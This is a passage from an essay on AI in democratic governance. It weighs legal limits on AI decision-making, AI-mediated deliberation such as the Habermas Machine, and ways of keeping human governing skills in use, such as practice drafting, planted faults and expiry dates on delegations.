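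Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced a human decision. Ryan Calo, the law professor who worries about deskilling, objected that such a rule needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom". Suppose a member asks an AI system for a bill banning phones in schools. The system writes twelve pages, including an exception for medical devices that she had not thought of. She reads the draft twice, changes the size of the fine and introduces the bill. On a strict reading of the rule, a phone company could ask a court to strike down the law because AI had chosen the exception, and many sound laws could be put in doubt the same way. On a lenient reading, her signature and the Assembly's vote are human decisions. The AI-written ordinance in Porto Alegre would then have been valid too, and the rule would hardly slow the loss of practice.

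The amendment might do some good before it took effect. Krell hopes it will lead voters to discuss what AI's role should be, and a statewide vote on the question would itself be an act of self-government.

According to *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026), federal authorities in the UAE may use AI to make decisions, but for discretionary powers AI may only analyse and recommend. Each law does not have to be amended separately to allow this, and authorities remain responsible for the decisions. TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* adds that authorities must disclose AI's role to people legally affected by a decision if that role was material. Existing rights to object and appeal remain.

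This helps to explain how an AI agent might issue trade licences under the new law. If anyone who meets five fixed conditions is entitled to a licence, checking them involves no discretion, and light oversight might be enough. But the ban on AI making discretionary decisions also gives a government that wants more automation a reason to replace discretion with fixed tests. Where an official can now excuse a late form, software might enforce a strict deadline. The ban would still apply, but to fewer decisions. The decree-law also does little to give citizens practice in governing, because the UAE's Federal National Council is an advisory body and only half of its members are elected.

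The European Parliament requires less of its members than its leaders' speeches might suggest. Stanciuc reports that its president, Roberta Metsola, told members that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues. For now, members don't have to disclose that AI helped them write an amendment, although staff have had to label such work since 2024. Upcoming guidelines will ask everyone to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work. Making them binding on members may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

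On 12 November, members of the European Parliament also voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that AI should not lead to purely automated political decisions. The resolution has no legal force. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that the resolution proposed an "AI observatory" to study, among other things, how AI affects democratic processes. If the observatory tested the Parliament's lawyers every year, it could supply some of the missing evidence on deskilling.

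All these rules are better at preventing an open transfer of power than a gradual one. A court can recognise a statute that makes an algorithm's output binding, but it would struggle to establish that a committee was overseeing AI drafts in name only.

### Whether a use spreads or concentrates power

Schneier and Sanders argue that democracies should use AI in ways that spread power instead of concentrating it. Their test does not depend on how much of a text AI wrote. Two legislators might use the same software on the same bill and get opposite results. One gives up some of her power by asking it to turn the party leadership's instructions into amendments. The other gains some by using it to read four thousand letters from voters and write a version that the leadership did not want.

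Several projects seem to pass. The Scottish Parliament is funding open tools for public deliberation, and the Japanese legislator Takahiro Anno and his party build their own software for engaging with voters. *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy* (Conzutti, 2026) examines how AI could strengthen parliaments against governments, which usually have far more expert staff. A parliament with its own analysis could contest a minister's figures and end a failing policy sooner. These uses help with the third and fifth premises because they give more people the means to challenge a decision.

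But power can be widely spread among people who are all losing their skills. If each of 600 legislators had a private AI adviser and stopped reading bills, no central authority would directly gain anything, but nobody could catch a fault that the advisers shared. The test can also give conflicting results for the same tool. The European Parliament is building a platform for sensitive work on its own systems, which reduces its dependence on technology companies but would lead many offices to rely on one system. Schneier and Sanders similarly accept judges choosing their own models but worry about a single product dominating the courts.

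### AI that helps people deliberate

AI could also give citizens more practice by making it easier for them to argue with one another. In the best-known experiment, researchers led by Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

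1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predictions as if counting ranked ballots, and shows the leading drafts to the group, who vote on them.
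5. People criticise the winning statement, and the system uses the criticisms to draft and select new versions.
6. The group votes again and chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in the fourth step strongly affects the result. Suppose two people in a group of five want to vote at 16, two want to keep the age at 18, and the fifth wants to try 16 in local elections first. If everyone else ranks the trial second, it beats each of the other options by three votes to two, even though only one person put it first. If three people had put voting at 16 first, that would have won, and the two who disagreed would have had to rely on the later round of criticism. The designers can choose a counting method that gives a minority more weight, so before the discussion starts, somebody has to make a political choice about how to count.

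Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants in Britain. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). Groups disagreed less after using the system, but not after discussing the questions without a mediator. The system at first gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, then gave the minority more than that after the criticisms. The researchers used Chinchilla, a much older model than today's, so these results are historical.

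The experiment measured agreement, so it gives little evidence about whether anyone became better at self-government. Participants practised stating a view and criticising a text, but the machine found the compromise, which Tocqueville's neighbours had to work out among themselves. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system does not inform participants about the issue either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from the scholar Volpe, that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. A good discussion that left a group divided but clearer about why would count as a poor result for the machine.

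More recently, researchers have tried to leave more of the thinking to people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the agreement for them. They think AI that writes the agreement, as the Habermas Machine does, risks replacing deliberation. They describe an experiment by Enríquez in which AI only asked people to set out arguments for their own position and supplied no information. Extreme positions became less common, and participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups. In another study, AI suggested more considerate wording to people arguing across party lines. Their conversations improved, but their opinions on policy did not change.

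AI could make such discussions available to far more people. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members and need trained staff, whereas software can summarise and moderate a discussion among thousands at little extra cost. If the discussions affected real decisions, they could make the third premise false by building civic capacity faster than delegation weakened it. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the parts have worked in carefully designed settings but do not yet work reliably everywhere.

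They also warn that people who let AI form their opinions may become less able to reason for themselves. A system that produces consensus without human argument "may achieve agreement without achieving the civic learning that makes agreement valuable". Their safeguards include offering several options instead of one recommendation, making AI's help optional, and requiring some effort from users. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), supports requiring effort. Designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that relies on user ratings to sell deliberation software would be tempted to remove those designs.

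*Habermolt* (2026) notes that people who use AI mediators must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This could bring in the views of people who have no time for meetings. But it would also remove the reading and writing, which anyone worried about citizens losing the skills of self-government would see as the practice they need.

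Using AI to facilitate deliberation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A town that used AI to run its meetings could hear mainly from people who already trust AI.

### Keeping skills alive

Airlines have faced the problem of unused skills for longer than parliaments have. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that pilots were making more mistakes when flying by hand, and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often when the workload was low. Under this guidance, the autopilot still flies most of the way, and pilots practise when a mistake is easy to correct.

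There is fairly good evidence that such practice matters. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study compared existing groups, so other differences between them may have contributed. It is harder to tell whether the guidance itself has made flying safer. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the aviation agency was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand, which shows the risk of not measuring practice.

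A parliament could copy the idea by having its staff draft some real bills without AI. It could choose one bill in 20 by lot, so that staff would not know in advance which skills they would need, and AI could check their draft for serious faults before the vote. This accepts delegation but keeps the third premise from coming true, because officials keep their skills. The parliament would also see regularly how well its people perform without the system. The US Naval Academy made a similar choice. It stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation, and resuming was easy because some officers still knew how to do it.

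Reviewers need a different kind of practice, because an excellent system makes almost no errors for them to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A later study by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Airports use a related method, projecting pictures of weapons onto scans of real bags.

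The imaginary transport ministry could plant ten faults a year among its 200 draft regulations. Its lawyers would then encounter a fault in about one draft in 20, instead of one in 500, and the ministry would know what share of the planted faults they caught. Legal reasoning differs from visual search, so the method would need its own trial. The ministry would also have to make very sure that it removed every planted fault before the minister signed.

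Expiry dates address the fifth premise. If a delegation ends after five years unless parliament renews it, members have to debate it again and may find a failure that nobody had noticed. But renewal can become a habit. In the 2001 Patriot Act, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. With AI, members might have no real alternative to renewal if letting the system lapse would stop pension payments. A stronger rule would require officials to run the service without the system for a month before each renewal. If they could not, parliament would learn that the delegation was no longer reversible, and would have time to fix this while the system still worked.

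Citizens' assemblies give people outside government practice in governing. An Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair, which ran from 2016 to 2018, recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions. Voters agreed by 66 per cent to 34 in a May 2018 referendum. Voters evidently do not just follow an assembly's lead, since in 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's work. These cases show that ordinary people can handle a hard question with time and expert help, but few people get to take part. In a town of 20,000 adults, an annual panel of 50 would involve 2,500 people over fifty years. An annual national assembly of 100 would involve 5,000 people over the same period, out of tens of millions.

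### What practice costs, and whether anyone takes it seriously

Keeping people practised in governing can do harm, and supporters of delegation can fairly ask who would bear it. If AI writes better laws, people could die because a hospital safety bill was written without it. Having the transport ministry's lawyers keep reading drafts closely would also waste money in most years. On the earlier figures, a full review cost £1,000 and saved £800, so reviewing 200 drafts a year would lose £40,000.

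That loss is like an insurance premium. In a year when a bad update made four drafts faulty, practised lawyers would catch about 2.4 more of the faults than lawyers who had lost their skill, saving £1.2 million, so the premium is worth paying if such a year comes more often than about once in 30. A similar calculation applies to whole bills. In the break-even model, leaving one bill in 20 to people would give up about 25 units of gain between failures, which is worthwhile if the practice shortens the average failure by more than five months. Both results depend on invented numbers, and nobody knows how much practice it takes to preserve these skills.

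A parliament can keep people practised with little loss of policy quality by leaving them decisions where a slightly worse result does little harm. A council could use AI heavily on flood modelling but let residents decide on bus routes and playgrounds, the decisions that Tocqueville thought taught people most. But practice may not carry over from one kind of decision to another, just as the Michigan voters' habit did not carry over to November elections. People who are good at siting playgrounds may be no better at judging a tax bill. Some of their practice would therefore have to be on hard subjects, with AI checking the result before it could hurt anyone.

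The second half of the objection is that people will not try hard at something they know is only an exercise. Staff have little reason to work hard on a draft they know will not be used, and citizens can tell when an assembly has no influence. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others, which angered many members. Mill would have expected people treated this way to stop trying.

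Practice in governing is most likely to work when people's decisions take effect. For example, a bill chosen by lot for members of parliament to write without AI becomes law if they pass it, buses follow the route that residents plan, and officials pay real pensions during a month without AI. This makes the practice more useful but also riskier, because mistakes have real consequences. It is hardest to justify when AI has worked well for years, because each human error then looks needless, and a finance minister looking for savings will notice the programme's cost before its benefits. A parliament could protect the practice by requiring it in statute and having an independent auditor publish the results, though a later parliament could repeal the statute.
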